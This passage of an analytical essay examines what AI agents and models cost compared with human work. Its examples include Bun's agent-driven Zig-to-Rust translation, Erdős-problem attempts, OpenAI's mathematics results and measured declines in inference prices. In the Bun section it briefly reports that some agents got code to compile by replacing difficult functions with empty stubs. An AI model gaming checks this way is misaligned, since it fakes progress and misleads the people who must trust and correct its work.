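In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the assumption of a constant failure rate was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that every model became less likely to fail per minute as a task went on. In Hamilton's version, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−(t/h)^k), where h is the time horizon and k is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At t = 5h, an agent needs about 6 attempts instead of 32. If each attempt costs 3% of the human price, the agent breaks even on tasks about 15 times as long as its horizon, and a tenfold fall in price extends that to about 35 times. Lower prices therefore help considerably more than *Agent economics*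 suggests.

Six attempts may still be too few for the hardest tasks, because here too the success rate is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 31% chance of success on one task and a 1% chance on another. The average chance is 16%, which suggests about 6 attempts per task, but the first task takes about 3 attempts on average and the second takes 100. Ord pointed out in his original post that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could make the failure rate appear to fall over time, even if it were constant for each task.

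Hamilton's curve also implies that agents are less reliable on short tasks. Under the constant rate, an agent succeeds 99% of the time on tasks about 1/70 as long as its horizon, but under Hamilton's curve the tasks have to be about 1/1,200 as long. The curve METR uses fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than Hamilton's. The data aren't enough to determine which curve is right, so nobody knows how short a task has to be before a company can leave it to an agent without checking the result.

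### Translating Bun for $165,000

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that this took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 working at once. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

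Three engineer-years are roughly 6,000 hours, so the agents cost about $27 for each hour of human work. At $120 an hour, the engineers would have cost $720,000, which makes the cost ratio about 23%. That is nearly eight times the 3% median for successful runs near METR's horizons. Part of the difference may come from the cost of making the code reliable, since Sumner had at least two other copies of Claude check each piece of code for faults and another apply the corrections.

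The human figure is Sumner's guess, but the conclusion would hold even if it were much too high. At $120 an hour, $165,000 pays for 1,375 hours, or about eight months of one engineer's time, and translating half a million lines by hand would very likely take longer. The bill leaves out Sumner's own time, including about three hours planning the translation with Claude and most of the 11 days supervising it. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. As Willison (2026) observes, Anthropic's employees don't pay for their tokens, so the project doesn't show that an outside company would have chosen to spend the money.

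The agents did not replace any wages, either, because the realistic alternative was to leave the code in Zig. Sumner says that his team would never have spent a year on the rewrite, because they would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features. Work that nobody would have paid people to do can become worth doing when agents do it for a quarter of the human price or less.

Sumner could not have produced the translation by having agents retry the whole task from scratch. Even an agent with a 100-hour horizon would need about 2^60 attempts at a 6,000-hour task, or roughly a billion billion, if its failure rate were constant. He instead divided the work into parts. The agents translated 1,448 files, then worked through some 16,000 compiler errors, then fixed the failing tests. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without translation, and they made more than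 a million checks. Sumner also had to step in when the agents interfered with one another's files early on, and later when some of them got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones.

About 92% of the 79 billion tokens were text the model had already processed and was rereading from a cache, which costs less than reading new text. The average price was therefore only about $2 per million tokens. The second analysis of METR's runs assumed that half of the tokens were new output, the most expensive kind. If METR's agents reread as much as Sumner's did, the true cost ratio would be below 3%. However, the analyst checked the assumption against METR's exact costs for a few tasks and found it reasonable.

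Despite a million checks, the translated version had 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The team has since fixed them and done 11 rounds of security review. The $165,000 does not include the cost of this work.

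## What open mathematical problems cost to attempt

Sumner could compare the agents' bill with an estimate of what engineers would have charged. An unsolved mathematical problem has no human price, because nobody has done the work. Such problems can show how much inference a model uses to do something for the first time. The evidence consists of case reports, and their value depends on how the problems were chosen and whether the failures were counted. Few developers count them. As the mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), "Successes are announced and failures are not."

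### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, fixed the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In August 2026 it listed 652 as unsolved. AI had already solved several others, but many of those were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. Bloom therefore picked 68 conjectures that he thought especially hard and interesting. A person who settled any one of them could expect to publish the result in a leading journal.

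Each model made one attempt at each conjecture, without a network connection but with mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers. To succeed, it had to write a proof or a disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An attempt ended when the model had used $300 of tokens or worked for 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 made a combined 272 attempts, costing up to $81,600 in total, without solving any of the problems.

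Astra could spend more than the nominal $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software charged the tokens at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half of Astra's. At Astra's own prices, the failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also solved a third problem in this run, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it went over the limit. This was problem 1, which Erdős first posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest number in such a set must grow at least in proportion to 2^n, where n is the size of the set.

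### Counting the failures

Under the fixed budget, 68 attempts cost at most $20,400, or $10,200 for each of the two solutions. The actual cost was about $37,000 for three solutions, or $12,400 each. Letting the attempts run from $300 to about $560 cost roughly $17,000 more and produced one more solution. The comparison is imperfect because the software used the wrong prices when it showed Astra its spending, and Astra might have paced its work differently with the right ones.

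Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all attempts, including the first run, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
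| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the compute for all of these attempts at more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per problem solved. The per-problem figure is not directly comparable with the $10,200, which covers one pass through this list under one set of rules. Across all the attempts, Epoch AI changed the budget and the agent, tried some problems more often than others, and paid Astra to solve problem 74 six times.

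The 14 successful attempts cost $4,566, about 2% of the money. Most of the rest went on problems that Astra never solved. On 56 of them it made 172 completed attempts. If each had had a 2% chance of success, all 172 would have failed only about 3% of the time, so the average chance was probably lower. Epoch AI spent roughly $1,100 per completed attempt, so another solution from this group would probably cost more than $55,000 by the same method. The chance of success may vary between problems, with a few that Astra would solve on the tenth try and many that it would never solve.

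Reporting only the cheapest successful attempt at each of the five problems would have made the experiments look far cheaper, at $1,586 in total, or $317 per problem.

It is hard to judge whether $10,200 or $44,000 is a lot to pay. Mathematicians have worked on most of these problems for decades without solving them, so there is no human cost to use in the cost ratio. If a mathematician costs a university $200,000 a year, the smaller sum pays for less than three weeks of her time and the larger for about eleven weeks, and few people would promise to settle a question from 1931 in eleven weeks.

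### What a proof checker saves

The 172 failures cost Epoch AI money but took no mathematician's time. A program called Comparator accepted a submission only after rechecking every step from scratch and confirming that it proved exactly the stated conjecture from Lean's standard axioms. Rejecting a wrong proof costs almost nothing, so the user pays only for the model's attempts.

When people must check the answers, the cost of a solution includes their time. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *c* and the chance of success is *p*, a solution costs (*a* + *c*)/*p* on average. At $2 per attempt and one success in a thousand, a solution costs $2,000 without checking, but $202,000 if an expert charges $200 to read each answer. Making the tokens ten times cheaper would then save less than 1%. A model that recognized its own failures would save much of the reading, but experiments on unchecked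 answers suggest that models are not good at this.

First Proof, a challenge that uses research problems with unpublished solutions, shows how much work human checking takes. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, its organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems in the second round and recruited thirty expert referees to mark the 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. Seven problems received at least one passing grade. Every new system would need a new round of marking, and the organisers could hardly have 172 attempts marked at a time. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) includes the company's attempts at all ten problems of an earlier set, so readers could see its failures too.

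At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, which checked them. Some solutions took days of computation, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later an OpenAI model solved five of the six within the contestants' time limit, in ordinary prose and without tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Former medallists marked its answers. Google also reached gold that year. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the company as saying that it gave its model more thinking time, good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints.

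The time needed fell from days to hours in a year, and the newer models did not need Lean. The price may not have fallen, because a company can finish sooner by running more copies at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the cost per problem when the critic Gary Marcus asked.

Formalizing a proof in Lean adds to the cost. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 with an 18-page written argument. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model with a $300 budget might find the right idea but run out of money before formalizing it, so the Erdős results may make the mathematics look more expensive than it is.

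A checker also can't verify that the formal statement captures the question people wanted answered. Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose work Adamczewski and Bloom describe, ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean by then, and it settled nine. These nine came from seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved only four. In one of the others, "density" had several possible meanings, and the agent settled the question for two of them but left it open for a third.

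Most of the expensive work people do has no formal statement. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a school reorganisation or an advertising campaign good, and experts who read the plans would disagree. A member of OpenAI's olympiad team told Scientific American that the tasks people associate with AGI will be more loosely specified and harder to mark.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI has produced the most impressive results and published some of the costs. In August 2026, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions and new bounds for problems whose main result nobody had improved on for at least ten years. An internal version of Astra found them. The tokens would have cost about $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, or about $4,000 at Astra's own prices, which is $400 per result.

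That is close to the $317 that Epoch AI's results give when failures are excluded, and OpenAI's figure seems to exclude them too. The company called the ten problems "a selection". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had also tried other major problems without success and hadn't spent much on each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, objected that the price should include the failures and part of the cost of developing Astra. In Epoch AI's experiments, the total cost was about 140 times that of the cheapest successes. The same multiple would raise OpenAI's $4,000 to more than $500,000, but nobody outside the company knows the actual multiple.

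In September OpenAI announced a much more expensive result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two of the institute's prize problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few others. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, about 10,000 agents then took 88 hours to produce a proof that the flow can break down, and Astra needed another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

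The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems they attempted. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public price, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. These estimates use the price of a different model and leave out the tokens that the agents read. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The cost was probably several times the prize, which OpenAI said it would not claim.

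Each agent wrote an average of 13 million tokens, worth $650 at Astra's price, which is not much more than a single failed attempt at an Erdős problem. The total reached $6.5 million because there were 10,000 agents, which could exchange messages. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes such groups as another way to turn inference compute into performance, at least up to a point. Nobody has published what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved on Navier–Stokes, so $6.5 million might be close to the minimum or many times too much.

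OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it released 722 manuscripts written by a still unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results, and that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Exceptions included work on the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture, where the extra effort would be most interesting to know.

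The rough success rate was one family for every eleven problems posed, although the two counts don't correspond exactly. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the whole exercise used about 12,000 hours, or 32 per family. But the three-hour figure may describe only the results that OpenAI published. OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to release and says that some of those without a Lean proof may contain errors.

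An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to publish the model, prompts and compute, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI withheld the prompts and compute for individual problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

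### The price of a first solution

How hard a problem is for people is a poor predictor of how much inference it takes to solve. Bloom chose problem 74 as one of the most difficult and interesting left on his site, and Astra solved it every time, once for $47. The one successful attempt at problem 571 cost $617, and Navier–Stokes cost millions.

A problem may become cheaper to solve soon after its first solution. Epoch AI keeps another collection of unsolved problems, whose answers a program can check, and GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 later solved the same problem at least some of the time. By July 2026, *About FrontierMath* (2026) gave the standard limit for a run as one million output tokens, which would cost $50 at Astra's price.

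Switching to a better model can help more than spending more on an existing one. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI had spent more than $220,000 on Astra to solve five. If the new model solved the others in about three hours each, they had become cheap to solve within two months. But OpenAI did not publish the compute used for each problem, and the ones from Bloom's list may have taken much longer than average.

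The missing budgets matter most for the 51 conjectures that nobody had solved. The new model may have failed on them after three hours or after three hundred. If it stopped after three hours, more inference might solve them at a price some buyer would pay, but if it ran for three hundred, solving them probably requires a better model. Epoch AI has proposed measuring how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts, which would help distinguish the two cases for any model that outsiders can run.

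## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Some of the Erdős problems may have become cheap to solve within two months of Astra's first solutions, and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles became cheap to solve in little more than a year. A few cases aren't enough to tell how quickly prices usually fall, so several groups have tried to measure this across many models. Their estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, partly because they priced different things.

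### Three prices that move separately

The price per token is what a developer or hosting company charges for, say, a million tokens. The price of a benchmark score is the least a user can pay to reach a given score on a fixed test, so it depends on both the number of tokens a model uses and the price of each. The price per completed task is what a user pays to get one job done, including any failed attempts.

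The price per token can rise while the price of a fixed capability falls. Epoch AI compared two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million that December. Token use fell almost ninefold but the total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost about three times as much.

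Two models that both score 27% on the same benchmark may solve different problems, and the cheaper one may get there by solving more of the easy ones. The price of reaching that score can therefore fall while the price of solving the hardest problem in the benchmark stays the same.

### Token prices

In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could match each score that well-known models had achieved on six benchmarks. The price per token of matching GPT-4's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would continue.

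The observed price falls are smaller than the reported annual rates. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that scored higher, cost 12 cents. The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure of 40-fold a year comes from a fitted trend line that starts above the actual price and ends below it. The figure of 900-fold a year appears to be extrapolated from the price of matching GPT-4o on the same test, which fell about 60-fold in seven months. Epoch AI later called the study less than ideal evidence, because it ignores how many tokens reasoning models use and is probably unusually vulnerable to models that have trained on the benchmarks.

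*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates much slower falls within each class of model. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-range models (1.6-fold). Du also reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Halving every 1.10 years would give only about a 44-fold fall over six years, so most of the 600-fold fall probably came from the arrival of cheaper classes of model.

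In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated the capability of 782 models from their scores on 64 benchmarks, then used a regression to compare the list prices of equally capable models from month to month. Across the market, the price per token for a given capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The prices of existing models fell only 7% a year, because developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price.

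The fall also came in steps. Half of it happened in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu's rate of 1.7-fold a year is lower than Epoch AI's figures partly because it averages over every model on sale, while a careful buyer would pick the cheapest. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and its price fell at most 2.3-fold a year. The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of benchmark scores and the period covered, since both of Zhu's rates start in January 2025, after the steep falls of 2023 and 2024.

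### The price of a benchmark score

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The annual fall was 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The paper calculates each model's price by multiplying the tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them at the time. It leaves out models that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

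The software figure comes from only 13 data points. Its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%, so the price of fixing a bug may not have fallen. With the dominated models included, the rates drop to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

The price of reaching the top band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. But the cost of running the best model available at each date rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold because the record score keeps rising. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, if the price of inference falls tenfold but the next percentage point takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

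Some of the apparent progress in AI came from spending more. At a constant cost per run, models improved on GPQA Diamond at about half the rate they did when cost could vary. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests.

*The Plunging Price of Thought*, published by Luke Emberson and David Roodman for Epoch AI in September 2026, provides the most recent series. It estimates the cost per question, including the tokens used, of reaching each level of performance on five benchmarks since 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports an average fall of 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year. The price of computing, by comparison, fell 1.51-fold a year between 1940 and 2001.

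Costs fell 39% to 43% a quarter on games, or about 7- to 9-fold a year, and 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics, or 16- to 19-fold a year. One example in the report is more extreme than the average. An OpenAI model released in January 2025 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004, a fall of at least 80-fold a year.

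Emberson and Roodman assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Most companies switch less often because they have to test each new model, so their savings will be smaller.

### The price of a completed task

Evidence on the price of completing a task is thin. Zhu built an index by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of evaluation tasks. One version of the index, starting in September 2025, rose at a rate that would more than double the price in a year. Another, starting in March 2026, fell at a rate of about 38% a year. Every uncertainty interval included no change, and Zhu withdrew a per-task result from an earlier version of the study.

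The main problem with Zhu's result is that he had only one token count for each model, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Emberson and Roodman's study, so his null result doesn't contradict their 13-fold fall.

Difficulty alone doesn't predict how fast prices fall. Erol and colleagues, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, tracked the cost-of-pass, the expected cost of getting a correct answer. It fell 24.5-fold a year on a set of standard competition problems but only 3.2-fold on the considerably harder 2024 AIME. If that pattern were general, prices would fall most slowly for the tasks that cost most to begin with. But Emberson and Roodman found steeper falls in mathematics than in games, and in the GPQA Diamond data the price of reaching the highest scores fell fastest.

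### Why the same work gets cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the price decline. Any company can host an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Among open models, the price of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mock AIME. They attributed the faster fall among all models to shrinking profit margins. To estimate progress in algorithms, they divided the open-model rate by the improvement in hardware, which left about 3-fold a year.

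They assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year, so a dollar buys 1.43 times as much compute each year. The Epoch AI analysis they cite instead reports in its title that performance per dollar improves by around 30%, or 1.3 times. With that figure, the remainder on GPQA Diamond is 3.5 instead of 3.2, so the conclusion hardly changes.

Epoch AI's February 2026 article lists distillation as one kind of algorithmic progress. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one. The small model keeps much of the large model's ability but needs fewer operations per token. Someone has to train the large, expensive model first, so distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper without creating new ones.

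Developers have also trained models to reason more concisely. Anthropic, for instance, made Claude Sonnet 4 much less wordy than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models can now also do more reasoning in a single pass (the calculation that produces one token), so some problems that used to need pages of working need only a few lines.

Other savings come from the software that serves the model. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which is faster than writing them one at a time. With sparse attention, the model relates each new token to only some of the earlier text. Servers also save memory by compressing the intermediate results they keep for text the model has already read, or by moving them to cheaper storage.

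Hardware has improved faster for running agents than the usual measure, raw operations, suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in raw operations grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw computing supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. Running agents also depends on memory and communication between chips, which a count of operations leaves out.

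Competition also affects prices. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze their token prices within six weeks in summer 2026.

### Is the burden temporary?

Ord argues that users must keep paying, on every task, for the longer outputs that reinforcement learning makes useful. Epoch AI agrees that this can be a significant burden at first but doubts that it lasts, because it estimates "very roughly" that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. The threefold fall in eight months in the FrontierMath example is about fivefold a year, at the low end of that range.

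Epoch AI imagines that the first AI to perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If prices fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fell fivefold a year, it would cost $10,000 and then $2,000.

The argument works for any one task, but AI keeps becoming able to do new tasks that are expensive at first. Suppose that each year AI becomes able to do work worth another 10% of all wages, and that each task stays too expensive for two years. At any time, AI would be able to do work worth 20% of all wages that people could still do more cheaply. The burden would be temporary for each task but ongoing for the economy. The share would be smaller if many tasks were affordable from the start. That seems to be the case for agents working near their time horizons, whose median cost on solved tasks was about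 3% of the human price.

Epoch AI also gives reasons to expect the fall in price to slow. Below some number of parameters, a model is probably too small to be a good general agent, however well its developer distils it. Once the cheapest model that can do a task reaches that size, developers can no longer save money by shrinking it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, failing more easily on unfamiliar inputs. This matters little on a multiple-choice test, but a model can encounter such inputs at hundreds of points in a long task.

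Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of distilled models, which would make prices appear to fall faster than they do for ordinary work. Zhu tested for a related problem, that newer models may have seen benchmark questions in training. He could check nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on his capability scale, and six showed a pattern consistent with this. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but lowered the estimated fall in token prices from 40% to 29% a year, a change within the estimate's margin of error. With a method that treats the capability estimates as exact, the estimate dropped from 59% to 32% a year.

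Emberson and Roodman found direct evidence that the decline slows. Averaged across their five benchmarks, the price of a given score falls 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a model first reaches it, but 32% a quarter (just under 5-fold a year) two years later. One plausible reason, given in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, is that a company with a new capability can charge extra until competitors catch up. Emberson and Roodman did not test this. If it is right, some of the early decline comes from falling profit, and the cost of computing the answer falls more slowly than the price.

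### Calculating the delay

The delay until affordable depends on the AI's starting cost C, the human price W and the factor f by which the AI's cost falls each year. After t years the AI costs C/f^t, which equals W when f^t = C/W. Taking logarithms gives the delay:

T = ln(C/W) / ln(f)

At its high setting, o3-preview cost an estimated $4,560 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, and ARC Prize put the human price at about $5. The ratio is 912, and its natural logarithm is 6.8, so T is 6.8/2.3, or about 3 years, with f = 10 and 6.8/1.6, or just over 4 years, with f = 5. The table applies the formula to the other measured rates. The token rows hold the number of tokens per puzzle constant.

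| Series | What it prices | Fall per year | Delay for the o3-preview puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Tokens, averaged over models on sale | 1.7-fold | 13 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 3 to 4 years |
| Emberson and Roodman | A question at a fixed score | 13-fold | 2.7 years |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold | 1 to 3 years |

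The delay depends much more on f than on C. Estimates of o3-preview's cost have ranged from about $2,900 to $30,000 a puzzle, but at f = 10 this changes the delay only from 2.8 to 3.8 years.

The price fell below $5 within about 14 months of the o3-preview test. By early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was scoring 98% at $0.52 a puzzle, a fall of nearly 9,000-fold, or around 2,000-fold a year. A tenfold annual fall would have brought the price down to only about $300 over the same period.

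Some of that speed may come from training on ARC material, but o3-preview's reliance on 1,024 samples per puzzle probably also contributed. When a task is expensive because a model needs many attempts, a better model that succeeds more often can quickly make it cheap, even if the price per token stays the same.

There is no such shortcut for a task that is expensive because every attempt takes thousands of necessary steps. Its price falls only as fast as tokens get cheaper or models learn to skip steps. If hardware alone were improving, at 1.3-fold to 1.43-fold a year, a task that started at 100 times the human price would take 13 to 18 years to match it.

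The formula also assumes a constant f, but Emberson and Roodman found that prices fall more slowly as time passes. Suppose the quarterly fall shrinks steadily from 66% to 32% over two years and then stays there. A task that starts at 10 times the human price then becomes affordable in about seven months, compared with eleven if its price falls at a constant 13-fold a year. For a task that starts at 912 times the human price, the delay hardly changes. At 100,000 times, it grows from four and a half years to nearly six. Assuming a constant average rate therefore overstates the delay for moderately expensive tasks and understates it for the most expensive.

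Costs that don't fall with the price of computing can lengthen the delay or make it permanent. If a person has to spend k dollars checking each result, inference has to cost less than W − k, so the delay becomes ln(C/(W − k))/ln(f). For a task that costs $2,000 in inference (C) and $200 in wages (W), the delay is one year if the price of inference falls tenfold each year (f = 10). With $150 of checking, it is 1.6 years. With $200 or more, the AI never becomes cheaper, even if its tokens are free.

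### Whether these series cover the hardest tasks

All these series track tasks that researchers can score cheaply and repeatedly. Emberson and Roodman used graduate science questions, a mock AIME, chess puzzles, mystery-game puzzles and the first three tiers of FrontierMath, but not Tier 4, the hardest. Gundlach and colleagues had one test that resembles paid work, SWE-bench Verified, and it gave their least certain result. Zhu's capability scale includes two benchmarks of economically valuable work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but he had scores for only eleven models on one and twelve on the other, too few to affect the index much.

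Most of the tasks were also cheap for AI from the start. Thirty cents is far less than a scientist would charge to answer a hard question in physics or chemistry, so AI was already cheaper than the scientist before the price fell 725-fold. The evidence for fast price falls therefore comes mainly from tasks that AI could do more cheaply than people as soon as it could do them at all.

Unsolved tasks can't appear in the data, because a price series begins when some model first reaches the required level. Recently solved tasks contribute only a few months of prices, which may be the months when prices fall fastest. A task that became possible but stayed expensive would be easy to miss, since benchmark runs often stop at a fixed budget and record such a task as a failure.

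In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so C is still unknown for that work. To measure f for the hardest tasks, researchers would need to fix a set of tasks in advance, test models on them every few months with budgets well above the human price, and record the cost of failed attempts. Zhu recommends at least measuring the tokens each model uses month by month, which is the simplest part of this.

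## How inference changes the size of the compute gap

Nobody knows how much inference the hardest paid tasks will take, because no AI model can do them yet, so anyone forecasting full automation has to assume a figure. Davidson assumed that AI would be cheaper than people at each task about as soon as it could do it, and that there would be plenty of chips to run it on. If the last tasks take far more inference than he allowed for, there might not be enough chips, or nobody might be willing to pay to use them for these tasks.

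### How many human-level AIs the world could run

Davidson estimated that the world's chips could run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time a developer trains the first one. He found that the compute needed to run AI rarely limited automation, since there are only a few billion workers to replace.

If every task took 1,000 times more inference than he assumed, the same chips could do the work of 10 billion AGIs, which is still more than the number of workers. If only the hardest tenth of the work took 1,000 times more, the average would rise about 100-fold, and the chips could do the work of about 100 billion AGIs.

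Most of this cushion comes from the size of the training run. A world that can barely complete a 1e28 FLOP run has far fewer chips than one that can complete a 1e36 FLOP run. The table keeps Davidson's other numbers fixed, so the chips always take four months to complete the training run and an AGI always needs 1e16 FLOP per second.

| Effective FLOP needed to train AGI | AGIs the world could run | If the hardest tenth of work takes 1,000 times more inference | If all work does |
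|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 10 trillion | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 1e34 | 100 billion | 1 billion | 100 million |
| 1e31 | 100 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 1e28 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The 1e31 row is the median of a second set of simulations, which Davidson ran because some people find his training requirements too high. In these simulations the median date for full automation is 2033 instead of 2043. At 1e31 there are too few AGIs to replace the world's workers even without extra inference, though there are enough to replace the tens of thousands of people who work on the most advanced AI software. At 1e28, a thousandfold increase in inference would leave hardly any AGIs. Davidson warns that below 1e28 there may be too few AGIs to speed up research much.

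The lower rows are probably too pessimistic. If AGI is easy to train, the largest training run will use only a small part of the world's chips, and the rest could run copies of the AGI. Davidson expected that in 2030 the world would have 10 to 100 times as much compute as the largest training run used. A smaller training run might also produce a smaller model that takes less compute to run.

The top row may be too optimistic, because the 10 trillion is based on effective FLOP. Davidson multiplies the compute for running AIs by the same software factor as the compute for training them. But an algorithm that lets a model learn from fewer examples reduces the compute needed for training, not the compute needed for each token. If 2 OOMs of the software progress before AGI applied only to training, the 10 trillion would fall to 100 billion.

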